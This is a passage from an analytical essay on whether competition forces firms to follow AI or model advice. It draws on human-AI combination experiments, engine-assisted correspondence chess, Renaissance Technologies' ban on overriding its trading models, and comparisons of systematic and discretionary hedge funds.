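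Badly run firms can survive. In the 2000s, the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. They found a long tail of poorly managed firms still in business. Poor management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son. These firms had been slow to adopt well-known improvements, though they were not refusing AI advice. Premise 3 is therefore strongest where margins are thin and customers can easily leave. Elsewhere, an established firm may be able to refuse good advice for a long time.

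### Whether people can pick what to refuse

Premises 1 and 4 are about how people and machines perform, so experiments can test them. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input, the arrangement in which a veto matters.

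The analysis used *g*, which measures a difference in performance in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average concealed two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

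| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, premises 1 and 4 both held. A firm that let these people decide would have got four more answers wrong in every hundred than a rival that always followed the AI. With the birds, premise 1 was false, and a firm that always followed the AI would have done 17 points worse than one that let people decide. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it. If that is right, premise 4 will usually be true wherever premise 1 is.

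Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and reach much the same conclusion.

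In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, although the analysis can't show that the division was the cause. Dividing the work gives people a useful role, but not necessarily a veto. For example, an officer could interview applicants and enter their answers into the scoring system, and the bank could still follow the resulting score every time.

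*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is evidence against premise 4. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, got 71% of questions right alone, above the human average. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also did better with it than without it on questions it could not solve, so they were not just copying its answers. A much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39% right alone, but the gap between the two models was much smaller when people worked with them. These people worked through questions with the AI, however, and someone who can only accept or reject a finished recommendation, such as an officer who sees only a number, may not get the same benefit.

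Forecasting is a harder test of premise 1 because it compares AI with people who are unusually good at the task. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, scores a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap more than 90% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a similar result for another group of elite forecasters.

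Premise 1 is therefore not established for the best forecasters, though it may well be true of an ordinary manager. Four of the ten Metaculus professionals beat every individual bot. The best bots were also much better than the rest, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A firm that can get only average advice may do better to rely on skilled people, so Premise 2 requires access to good advice.

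A tie in accuracy also leaves premise 4 unsettled. If a person and a bot are equally accurate but make unrelated errors, the average of their forecasts will have half the expected squared error of either forecast alone. The person's forecast therefore adds accuracy even though it is no better than the bot's.

A person's veto can go from helping to hurting as the advice improves, even if the person stays just as skilled. Reviewer A caught 40 of the 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and spoiled 10 of the 900 right answers. Suppose better advice is right 990 times in 1,000, and A catches and spoils the same proportions as before. A now corrects 4 of the 10 errors but spoils 11 right answers, so the number of right answers falls from 990 to 983. At these rates, A spoils more answers than A corrects once the advice is right more than about 97.3% of the time.

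That calculation would be too pessimistic if A could easily see the remaining errors. For instance, the system might still fail mainly on applicants whose circumstances had just changed, and an interview could reveal nearly all of those cases. Premise 4 therefore depends less on how skilled a person is than on whether the person knows something the system doesn't.

### Being wrong in company

Managers may follow common advice to protect their reputations, even when it gives their firm no advantage. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) show in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about how employers see them can have good reason to copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information, which is then lost to society.

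*Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), explains the model. Able managers see part of the same truth, while the rest see unrelated noise, so a manager who agrees with others is more likely to be able. Luck also affects investments, so able managers can all be wrong at once. Whatever the result, managers look better if they did what others did, because they can share the blame.

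An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Half of all managers are able. The able managers all receive the same signal about an investment, which is right 80% of the time, while the other managers receive signals no better than a coin toss. An employer sees what two managers decided and how the investment turned out, and assumes that each followed their own signal. The employer can then calculate the probability that the second manager is able.

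| Second manager's decision | Chance that the second manager is able |
|---|---|
| Right, and the same as the first manager's | 65% |
| Right, and different from the first manager's | 53% |
| Wrong, and the same as the first manager's | 46% |
| Wrong, and different from the first manager's | 13% |

Suppose the second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's decision. She doesn't know whether she is able, and her signal is as likely to be right as his. The employer will on average put her chance of being able at 33% if she follows her signal and about 56% if she copies him. She therefore copies him, and the employer never learns her signal. The example exaggerates the reward for copying, because an employer who expected it would treat agreement as weaker evidence of ability, but she would still have reason to fear being wrong alone.

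Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that, except in degenerate cases, managers in this model can herd even if able managers' signals are uncorrelated. The temptation to copy is therefore more general than Scharfstein and Stein believed.

When most banks use the same score, a manager who followed it and lost money on loans in a recession can point to all the other banks that did the same, while a manager who lost as much by going against the score has to explain the losses alone. Alchian made a similar point in 1950, writing that imitation spares people from making decisions that become "inexcusable" if they turn out to be wrong.

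This kind of pressure requires only that employers compare managers with one another. It can exist even if the advice is no better than human judgement and the bank loses no customers, and it could persist at a bank with no rivals if its managers hoped to work elsewhere. The bank could reduce it by judging overrides on the reasons officers recorded at the time, regardless of how the loans turned out, but other employers might still look only at the results.

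## Correspondence chess, where every player may use an engine

Correspondence chess nearly meets the argument's first three premises: the advice beats human judgement, every rival can get it, and those who do worse lose. Opponents send each other moves over months or years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, lets all players consult engines, programs that search ahead from a position and score the possible moves. Since January, its rules have explicitly required all rated events to allow computers (ICCF, 2026).

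A championship final normally has 17 players, and each plays all the others at once. The standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves. Players enter their own moves on ICCF's server, and no boss tells them to follow the engine. They have the time, knowledge and freedom needed for a real veto, but whether the veto helps them is less clear.

Engines have been stronger than the best humans for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) note in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that today's strongest engines, notably Stockfish, are far better than Deep Blue. Stockfish is also free. Players can lose a title or a place in the next round, but rarely an income. Jon Edwards, a chess writer, won the 32nd world championship in 2022. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) warned newcomers that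 chess at this level is expensive and leads to no meaningful pay.

Players do not have quite equal access to computing power. Edwards believed that the Russian team did badly in the correspondence Olympiad mainly because sanctions had kept Russian players from getting powerful computers. But a Russian, Sergey Osipov, tied with Edwards on points in the 32nd final, and three of the ten players who shared the next title were Russian. Even if these players had weaker computers, they matched their best rivals on points.

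### When people improved on the engine

A player can gain by refusing advice even when the adviser is much stronger. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, did better than the best engines alone. The engines were already superhuman, but the players reported that they had worked out where their own judgement was better than the engines'. Freestyle chess therefore met the first premise but not the fourth, that people cannot gain by choosing which advice to refuse.

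Shoresh then built an artificial centaur from Maia, a program that imitates human moves, and Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In principle the pair could play much better than either program alone. Shoresh also trained a network to recognise which partner had the advantage in a given position, and it did this better than a chess expert. So human chess judgement may be useful even if no human has a veto, because a machine can learn when to use it.

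As engines improved, people had less to add. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov observed that centaur players at first handled strategy and left tactics to the computer, but later moved towards "quality control", checking that the computer's moves fitted their broader aims. The skills that mattered also changed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments. Players who were better at ordinary chess did not tend to be better with an engine, and sometimes tended to be worse.

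ICCF championship results show how often one engine-assisted player beats another, but not whether the players improve on the engine, because no engine competes without a human player.

### From twelve wins to none

Hans Berliner won the 5th championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Later champions won far fewer games. Marjan Šemrl won six in the 24th final, which ended in 2012, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. Leonardo Ljubičić won four in the 28th, and Aleksandr Dronov won three in the 29th, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. Edwards won two in the 32nd.

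| Final | Draws | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 28th (2013–2016) | about 87% | about 13% |
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 119 of 136 | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 126 of 136 | 10, all because a player died |
| 34th (from December 2024) | all games finished by August 2026 | none so far |

The 28th and 32nd finals look similar in their share of draws, but one player's losses lower the share in the 32nd. Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 games, while the other 16 players drew 116 of the 120 games among themselves. Bock's losses may be weak evidence about the effect of refusing advice. In the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a commenter ran a couple of those games through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even.

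A fairer comparison leaves out the bottom three players in each final. In the 28th final, the top 14 drew 94% of their games against each other, according to a reader's comment on Fischer's (2016) report on that final, *A 30 month tournament*. In the 32nd final, the top 14 drew 90 of their 91 games, or 99%.

The exception was a game Edwards won, and it decided the title. Edwards and three others finished on nine points with two wins each, one of them against Bock. The next tie-break gives players the full score of every opponent they beat and half the score of every opponent they drew with. Apart from Bock, the player Edwards beat finished half a point higher than the players the other three beat, so Edwards won by 68.25 to 68. One of Edwards's two wins resulted from a clerical error.

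In the 33rd final, nobody won a game by playing better. All ten wins came from the sudden death of Dronov, the former champion, and the ten players who received them shared the title. Tani (2025) described this result to ICCF's congress as "perhaps paradoxical" in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Dronov had already drawn his other six games, and the remaining 16 players drew all 120 games among themselves. ICCF has since changed its rules so that adjudicators decide most such unfinished games.

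The 34th final began with 15 players because ICCF could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. In the next year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) wrote that 54% of the games (about 57 of 105) had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" The remaining games could still produce a winner, since the longest games tend to be those in which a player is still trying to win.

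### What champions say they add

Edwards insists that the best players do not let the computer choose their moves. They pick openings that suit them, study earlier games with similar pawn positions, and decide which ideas the engine should examine. In a 2017 game that Edwards won against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards wanted to play a bishop move on move 12 that engines rejected, even after days of searching, because it seemed to lose a piece. Edwards overrode the engine's first recommendation, then confirmed the choice by starting the engine from a position several moves later, just after a sacrifice, where it scored White as winning.

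Ljubičić described the work similarly, saying that no significant result is possible without engines and that success depends on having the time and patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent" (The Washington Times, 2016). He spent two to three hours a day on the final, and twice that at weekends.

Even Edwards did not always look for something better than the engine's move. In three of his games with Black in the final, he let the computer find the draw, because his opponents had chosen lines where it could easily do so. A draw with Black was good enough, and he saved his effort for his games with White.

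Šemrl's account of the same work is much less flattering. In ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), he describes copying the game into a chess program, turning on the engine, walking the dog for a few hours and then entering the engine's move. By his account, players had kept formal authority over their moves but given up most of the real authority. The document dates the loss of the "human factor" to more than a decade earlier, when Edwards was still trying to reach the final.

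Both champions had reasons to exaggerate. One of Fischer's readers pointed out that nobody who wins a title wants to say that the computer made every move. Šemrl was promoting a tie-break he had designed, which was meant to bring the human factor back. Their accounts are also compatible if an evening's engine search is enough for a draw and only the long hours offer any chance of a win.

### Edwards against Osipov

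Edwards's longest game in the final, against Osipov, was his most ambitious attempt to find something the engines could not. He had White and chose a rare opening, partly because Osipov had once handled it inaccurately. It also tends to lock the pawns together, which gives both sides time to rearrange their pieces behind them. On move 10 Edwards made a knight move that the engines rated poorly, because his long-term plan needed the knight on that square.

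The pawns were nearly fixed by move 27. Black had a pawn on b6, and Edwards wanted to force it to advance three squares, to b3. He believed he could then move his king to safety, line up both rooks on the other side of the board and break through against any defence.

The first step was to threaten the pawns on that side so that Black would push the neighbouring pawn to a4, which worked on move 29. The second was to force the b-pawn from b6 to b5, which took until move 71. Edwards's two servers could together examine nearly 100 million positions a second, and he ran them for five days or more on every move. They repeatedly gave more than a dozen moves the same score. They helped him find the best square for each piece, but he says they never found the plan.

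Edwards then had to contend with the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The count had reached 37 when Black's pawn moved and reset it. Edwards thought he could force the pawn's third step, from b5 to b4, but only by manoeuvring for more than 50 moves, and Osipov could have claimed a draw before then. So Edwards instead exchanged a pair of pawns and advanced another pawn up the centre, past the black pawns that could have stopped it. He kept a slight advantage but could not win, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

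Edwards's knight move on move 10 was an override, since the engines ranked other moves higher. Most of his later choices were not overrides, because a player who picks one of a dozen moves tied for the top score isn't rejecting any advice. Edwards had the most room for his own judgement in such positions, where the engine recommended no single move.

A position that an engine scores as even can still be difficult for a person to play. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) found that in openings a strong engine scores as exactly even, human results favoured one side in a pattern that chance does not plausibly explain. Edwards was looking for such positions, but his opponents had engines too, so they didn't have to solve the difficulties alone.

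The game is good evidence that a person could form a plan that engines of the time did not suggest, but weak evidence that the plan would have won, because Edwards never got to carry out the last two steps. In an interview with Carter (2023), *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, he said winning was still possible because computers "remain miserable planners". His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) is gloomier. It says that engines based on neural networks had changed everything within about two years, and that slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns might now be the main hope left to humans. The 33rd final, in which nobody won a game on the board, supports the gloomier view.

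### What the draws prove

The draws show that refusing the engine's advice very seldom wins a game, but not how often players refuse it. Suppose two players each draw a 40-move game. One always plays the engine's first choice, while the other picks a different but equally good move ten times. The first player departs from the engine's first choice on 0% of moves and the second on 25%, but the tournament table shows half a point for each.

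Uri Blass, a contributor to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023), would have been surprised if every move in the final had been Stockfish's, because players can also draw with moves that Stockfish does not suggest but does not count as mistakes. Blass also believed that all the players checked their moves with Stockfish before sending them. If so, players sometimes chose a move first and then might reject it because of the engine's score, whereas a loan officer reviewing a score starts with the score and decides whether to follow it.

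Players are under strong pressure to check their moves because a single mistake is so damaging. Ljubičić told Fischer's readers that when more than 85% of games end in draws, a player who loses one should expect to finish near the bottom. A player therefore has little reason to choose a move that the engine scores as clearly worse, but is free to choose among the moves it scores as equal. In the 33rd final, that freedom did no harm, since nobody lost on the board, but it didn't win anyone a game either.

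Counting how often moves match the engine's first choice would help, but the count would need careful interpretation. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating in games where engines are banned, notes that relying only on agreement with an engine has known pitfalls. Some methods of detecting cheats therefore allow for the player's strength and the difficulty of the position, since anyone would match the engine when there is only one sensible move.

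In correspondence chess it is also unclear which engine a player's moves should be compared with. One of Fischer's readers suspected that players run several engines and pick a favourite from the two or three highest-rated moves. A move could then differ from one engine's first choice but match another's. An engine's evaluation of a move can also depend on the position where its search starts, as it did in the Lobanov game. A useful count would have to record what the engines recommended when the player moved and how much worse the chosen move scored.

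### Changing the rules

One player can't do much about the draws, but ICCF can change what all players compete for. Players in its multi-stage events must already win more games than they lose to advance, so drawing every game is usually not enough. This gives them a reason to take risks, but a risk works only if the opponent makes a mistake, and opponents with engines rarely do.

Šemrl's tie-break rewards players for predicting their opponents' moves. On each move in a set part of the game, usually moves 11 to 40, players must also enter at least one guess at the opponent's reply and their own answer to it. Each correct guess earns a point. The player with more points wins the prediction contest for that game, and Black wins it if the points are equal. These wins separate players who finish level in the tournament.

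A player who always follows the engine is easy to predict, because the opponent can run the same engine. ICCF therefore expects players to look for moves outside the computer's suggestions. The tie-break gives them a reason to choose a less obvious move among equally good ones, but not a bad move. In the test tournament, every game finished by June 2024 had still ended in a draw, but the new tie-break clearly separated the players. ICCF now offers it as an option for individual tournaments and, in its own events that use it, waives the requirement for more wins than losses.

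Another proposal would split the points unequally in some draws. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) reports that draws make up around 98% of games in many tournaments and describes a 78-game trial of a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar. A player who ends a drawn game with more pieces or pawns can get three points to the opponent's one, while an even draw gives each player two. One reader objected that players would avoid sacrifices and become even more cautious.

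ICCF's server has also hosted an event in which players had to start from set openings, like those used in contests between engines. One participant in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) looked forward to a tournament in which 99% of the games would not be draws. But many of the wins in such a tournament might come from the lopsided starting positions rather than from anything the players added. ICCF has also created a world title in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes prepared openings much less useful.

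Players who dislike engines can enter the Correspondence Chess League of America's "Traditional" events, which don't allow them, instead of its "Advanced" events, which do, according to the league's *Rules of Play*. The league has to monitor Traditional games for secret engine use, since a player who cheated would have a large advantage.

The many draws have not driven most players away. Tani described entries to the championship as stable in 2026, and the number of players in the opening stage rose from 180 to 221. Entries to ICCF's tournaments for earning titles fell by about 8% in 2025, however, and the final is still hard to fill. Tani has scheduled the next one for 2027 "with the hope" of finding 17 players. People who play for enjoyment can accept a contest that nobody wins, but a firm whose shareholders expect a return has less freedom to do so.

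### What chess leaves out

Unlike loan officers, chess players have almost no soft information that could help them improve on the advice. The players and their engines all have the full position. Edwards did use knowledge of Osipov's earlier play, but it came from public game records.

Draws also limit how much one player can gain over another. Once both players avoid serious mistakes, better advice may not change any results. Most businesses have no such limit, because a slightly better forecast can still earn slightly more money. The disadvantage of refusing advice could therefore keep growing in business after it has stopped mattering in chess.

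Chess has no customers who might pay extra for a human decision and no patients who might sue over a bad one. Its players also agree on what counts as success, because a win is worth one point however the player achieved it. A bank, by contrast, may want profit, fairness to applicants and a good reputation, and an officer who overrides the system's score may be giving one of these more weight than the system does.

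## Quantitative trading and the rule against overriding the model

Models choose the trades at a "systematic" investment fund, while people choose them at a "discretionary" fund, often with a model's advice. Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the systematic firm Renaissance Technologies, had a low opinion of models that only advise. Renaissance gives its models autonomy and has a rule against staff overriding them.

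### From signal to trade

A systematic fund's researchers search past data for signals, patterns that help predict prices. Fin24's *Meet the scientists who makes the world's most money* (2016), a repost of a Bloomberg article, includes an example from Peter Brown, now Renaissance's chief executive. French shares were slightly less likely to rise when it was cloudy in Paris. The pattern held only just over half the time, so the signal earned little alone, but Renaissance combines a great many weak signals. Its researchers check whether each new one adds anything to the others and then decide how much weight to give it.

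The combined signals produce a forecast for each share or currency. The system uses the forecasts to decide how much of each to hold, weighing the expected profit against the risk and the cost of trading. It then sends orders to the market, ideally without pushing prices against the fund. Renaissance holds some positions for seconds and others for months, and its staff check that the actual trades match those the model specified.

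People could intervene at any of these steps, but cancelling one order is very different from changing the system that produces all of them. A trade-level veto is the right to reject or resize a single trade, while a system-level veto is the right to change the model, cut the fund's total risk or switch the model off. A bank would make the same distinction if it stopped its officers from approving individual applicants whom the score would reject but let its directors change the limit.

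Nobody at Renaissance was supposed to overrule the trading model, but the people who wrote it had a great deal of authority. In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), Brown recalls that when he arrived in 1993, the firm's simulator made money on shares while its trading system consistently lost it. The staff planned to make the two programs agree by reading the code carefully, which Brown thought hopeless. His colleague Robert Mercer told him that the way to control the company was to take over the code. The two men rewrote the whole system, and by about 1996 they were in charge of share trading.

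### Why Simons banned overrides

In a public lecture in San Francisco in October 2014 (AMS, *The 2014 Einstein Public Lecture in Mathematics*, 2014), Jim Simons stated the rule as "we never override the computer" (transcribed in Hopkins, *Jim Simons*, 2021). His reason was that you can't work out from studying the past whether the boss would have come in and changed his mind.

Simons had made the same argument at MIT in December 2010, where he applied it directly to advisory models. In the passage transcribed by Alpha Architect (2013), he said that some firms have a model that advises the trader, who takes the advice if he likes it. He said this was not science, because a firm can back-test a model, or run it on historical data to see what it would have earned, but can't back-test how a trader felt when he got out of bed thirteen years ago. He concluded that if you trade with models, "you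 just slavishly use the models".

A firm could take years to learn whether a trader's overrides help. Suppose a trader cancels 100 of the model's trades in a year, and 55 of them would have lost money. If half of the model's trades lose money, cancelling 100 at random would avoid about 50 losing trades, with a standard deviation of 5, so the trader did only one standard deviation better than chance. At the same rate it would take four years to reach two standard deviations, and the market might have changed by then. Researchers can test a fixed model on thousands of past trades before the firm risks any money on it.

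This is a good reason to be unsure whether overrides help, but it doesn't prove that they hurt. A firm could record every cancelled order and what it would have earned. It could also turn the boss's instinct into a rule, such as halving all positions after a 10% loss, and back-test it, which would make the intervention part of the model. Judgement that nobody can write down still can't be tested, and in lending that includes the soft information that can make an officer's override useful.

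The rule began for personal reasons that had little to do with competition. In the fuller transcript of the MIT talk, *This 1 hour MIT lecture by Jim Simons* (2026), Simons describes an earlier period when he and a colleague traded on their own judgement and multiplied their investors' money by 12 in two years, which he put down largely to luck. He gave up that way of trading while it was making him a lot of money, because feeling like a genius one morning and an idiot the next "didn't seem to be a way to live your life". By 1988 he had decided to use only models.

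Renaissance's main fund, Medallion, went on to earn almost 80% a year before fees, according to Fin24. A firm can therefore do extraordinarily well without letting people veto individual trades. How much the ban on vetoes contributed is much less clear, because rivals also credit the firm's computers, data and close attention to trading costs.

### When Renaissance intervened anyway

Brown lists "no interference" among the firm's principles, but he told Goldman Sachs that on rare occasions the firm cuts back because the model doesn't properly account for some risk. He also described four crises in which people had to decide whether to leave the system alone.

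In March 2000, as the dotcom bubble was bursting, the head of risk control worried about the size of the fund's positions in internet shares. Brown told him that the computer knew what it was doing. The fund then took large losses three days in a row. Brown offered to resign for failing to appreciate the risk, and Simons refused. The risk head's objection was sound and came early enough to act on, but Brown rejected it because he trusted the model.

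In August 2007, however, Renaissance overrode its model. Several large quantitative funds were losing heavily, and Brown rushed back from holiday to meet with Simons, Mercer and the head of risk control. Simons was frightened and wanted to cut positions sharply. The model was predicting larger gains than Brown had ever seen, because other funds were dumping similar holdings at absurd prices, and he argued that Renaissance should, if anything, buy more. The other three disagreed. The firm kept cutting, though more slowly than it would have without him, and prices then rebounded strongly.

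Bloomberg's account differs from Brown's. It reports that Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of the fund, in a few days, but that executives were only on the verge of selling when the market recovered. Brown was in the room, so his version deserves more weight, although he was speaking 16 years later and the story reflects well on him. If he is right, Simons was the most eager to depart from the model in 2007, three years before he told his MIT audience to follow models slavishly.

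In the autumn of 2008, two executives from a firm that held some of Renaissance's money came to assure Brown that the money was safe. Brown was inclined to believe them. Simons relied on soft information, reasoning that they would not have asked for the meeting unless their firm was in real trouble. Renaissance took its money out shortly before the firm disappeared. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, Renaissance's staff noticed absurd prices and delayed data, and stopped trading for a while.

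The interventions Brown described in these episodes concerned the fund's total risk, the safety of its money or the quality of its data. Brown did not describe anyone rejecting an individual trade because it looked foolish. The withdrawal in 2008 saved money, while the cuts in 2007 probably cost some. Brown learned from 2007 to keep enough in reserve "to just hang on". A firm without reserves may have to abandon its model just when the model's forecasts are most valuable.

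### When similar models sell together

The losses of August 2007 fell almost entirely on quantitative funds. Khandani and Lo (2007) found that funds trading shares with models took heavy losses on 7 and 8 August. Many of the worst-hit funds had bought some shares and bet against others so that market-wide movements would largely cancel out. This protected them from a general fall in prices, but not from other funds selling the same shares.

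Borrowing can make such selling lead to more selling. Take a simplified fund with 100 of its own money and 400 of borrowed money, all invested in shares. If the shares fall by 4%, its holdings are worth 480. It still owes 400, so its own money has shrunk from 100 to 80, a loss of a fifth. If its lenders or its own risk limits cap its holdings at five times its own money, it must sell 80 of shares to get down to 400. That pushes the price down further, and every fund with the same holdings and the same limit then has to sell too.

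In a letter to investors that month, quoted by Bloomberg, Simons wrote that other hedge funds "undoubtedly" shared some of Renaissance's signals. This could happen without any fund copying another, because researchers who study similar data with similar methods often find the same patterns.

Much of the damage in the episode came from managers cutting positions, as Renaissance's did, while some of the models were forecasting a rebound, so obedience to the models doesn't fully explain it. Each manager had a sensible reason to sell, and that reason grew stronger as others sold. A human veto makes a market safer only if people use it differently from one another, and frightened managers with the same losses tend to use it the same way.

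The same exposure remains in newer funds. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2025) finds that the returns of hedge funds that use AI move together more than those of other funds. Oninvest, a financial news site, describes a milder repeat of 2007 in July 2025, when cheap shares that many funds had bet against rose sharply and hurt quantitative funds all at once.

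### Systematic and discretionary returns

If overriding good models loses money, discretionary funds should do worse than systematic ones. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Man vs. Machine*, using data on 9,137 hedge funds from June 1996 to December 2014. Of these, 6,955 were equity funds, which trade shares, and 2,182 were macro funds, which trade mainly on broad movements in markets such as currencies, bonds and commodities.

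The researchers counted a fund as systematic if its description contained any of six terms, such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model". To reduce the bias towards successful funds, they kept closed funds in the sample and dropped returns from before each fund joined the database. They also excluded small funds and duplicates. Then they estimated how much of each group's return came from well-known sources of risk, such as a general rise in share prices. The remaining return, called alpha, is the closest thing here to a measure of skill.

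| Fund type | Return before risk adjustment | Alpha | Volatility after adjustment | Alpha divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

All returns are yearly averages after fees, in excess of short-term interest. Systematic macro funds lead discretionary ones by 3.28 points of alpha, but the gap is only 1.66 standard errors from zero, short of the two that researchers usually want. The systematic funds' returns also swing about twice as much. Part of the gap comes from the adjustment for volatility. Both kinds of macro fund tended to gain when markets became turbulent, a kind of insurance that usually costs money, and adjusting for this adds 3.21 points to the alpha of systematic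 funds and 1.28 to that of discretionary funds. Among equity funds, the difference in alpha is a tenth of a point, far too small to mean anything.

All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, whose AHL division runs systematic funds, so they had a reason to present such funds favourably. However, they argue only that investors' distrust of systematic funds may be unjustified, and they say explicitly that these funds are not intrinsically better.

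*Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models* (Chuang and Kuan, 2025) repeated the comparison for 1994 to 2015, using a language model to classify the funds. Systematic funds again had higher average alphas in most comparisons, but among funds that look for undervalued companies, discretionary funds had the higher average. Under one standard risk adjustment, 15% of discretionary macro funds had an alpha clearly above zero, compared with 10% of systematic macro funds. A higher average therefore didn't mean that more funds had demonstrable skill.

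Machines have even less of an advantage among ordinary mutual funds. Miguel and Chen (2021), in *Do machines beat humans?*, examined whether American share funds that did well kept doing well. According to Oninvest's summary, the study covered 3,915 funds from 2000 to 2019, 217 of them quantitative, and the quantitative funds had no lasting advantage. Those that did badly tended to keep doing badly, while the winners tended to fall back.

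These comparisons cannot measure how overriding a model affects performance, because discretionary managers may have ignored a model, followed it nearly every time or never had one. Harvey and colleagues found that the word "quant" appears more often in descriptions of discretionary funds than of systematic ones, so many managers in the "human" group were probably already taking a model's advice.

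### Clients who picked from the list

Joel Greenblatt, an investor who teaches at Columbia University, accidentally came closer to measuring overrides. His firm sold a stock-picking formula that ranks companies by how much they earn on their capital and how cheap their shares are. Greenblatt (2012), in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*, explains that clients could choose a professionally managed account, in which the firm followed the formula for them, or a self-managed account, in which they made some of their own choices among the top-ranked shares.

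According to GuruFocus' *Joel Greenblatt*, the managed accounts, which followed the formula, gained 84.1% over two years (about 36% a year), while the self-managed accounts, whose owners picked from the formula's list, gained 59.4% (about 26% a year). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 62.7%. The clients who picked their own shares had avoided many of the biggest winners. Shares near the top of the list were cheap for reasons reported in the newspapers. Clients rejected them because of this real information, but the low prices already reflected it.

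Clients chose their own type of account, so the two groups may have differed from the start. People who wanted to pick shares may have been unusually confident, or quicker to sell in a bad month, so we can't infer from the result how a typical client or a professional would have done with the same list. This matters less for judging what these particular clients lost, because a share earns the same return whoever owns it. If both groups invested over the same dates and paid similar fees, the gap came from what they bought and when. Some of it could still come from holding cash while the market rose, which has little to do with rejecting particular shares.

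The formula was also less impressive than the comparison with the S&P 500 suggests. LeCompte found that from May 2009 to June 2011 the managed accounts did not materially beat cheap index funds that held smaller companies or weighted every company equally. Kreft found in a master's thesis that the formula produced alpha until about 2010 but not from then until 2021. Greenblatt's clients would have been wise to follow the formula in the first two years, but a client who concluded from those years that nobody should ever override it would have kept following it after it stopped working.

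### Why discretionary funds survive

Good trading advice tends to lose its value as more people follow it. An early scientist at Renaissance Technologies noticed that certain options and futures markets closed 15 minutes apart, and the firm profited from the gap for a time. Once other traders exploit such a gap, prices adjust and the profit disappears. On a larger scale, Chen and colleagues found that funds using AI did better than other hedge funds at first but lost most of their lead as AI-driven investing grew.

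This weakens the argument that rivalry makes advice compulsory, because its first two premises work against each other. When every fund can get the same forecast, trading on it no longer beats the market by much, so a manager who ignores it gives up little. A credit score is different, because a second bank's use of it doesn't make the first bank's applicants any more likely to repay.

The best advice, however, is not for sale. Renaissance keeps its signals secret and had bought all outside investors out of its Medallion fund by 2005. Medallion also can't grow until it drives everyone else out of business. A fund that earned 40% a year and reinvested everything would be about 29 times as large after ten years, but Simons found that too much money hurts returns, so Renaissance capped Medallion at about $10 billion and paid out the profits every six months. Other managers lose some trades to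 Medallion, but they can keep their clients.

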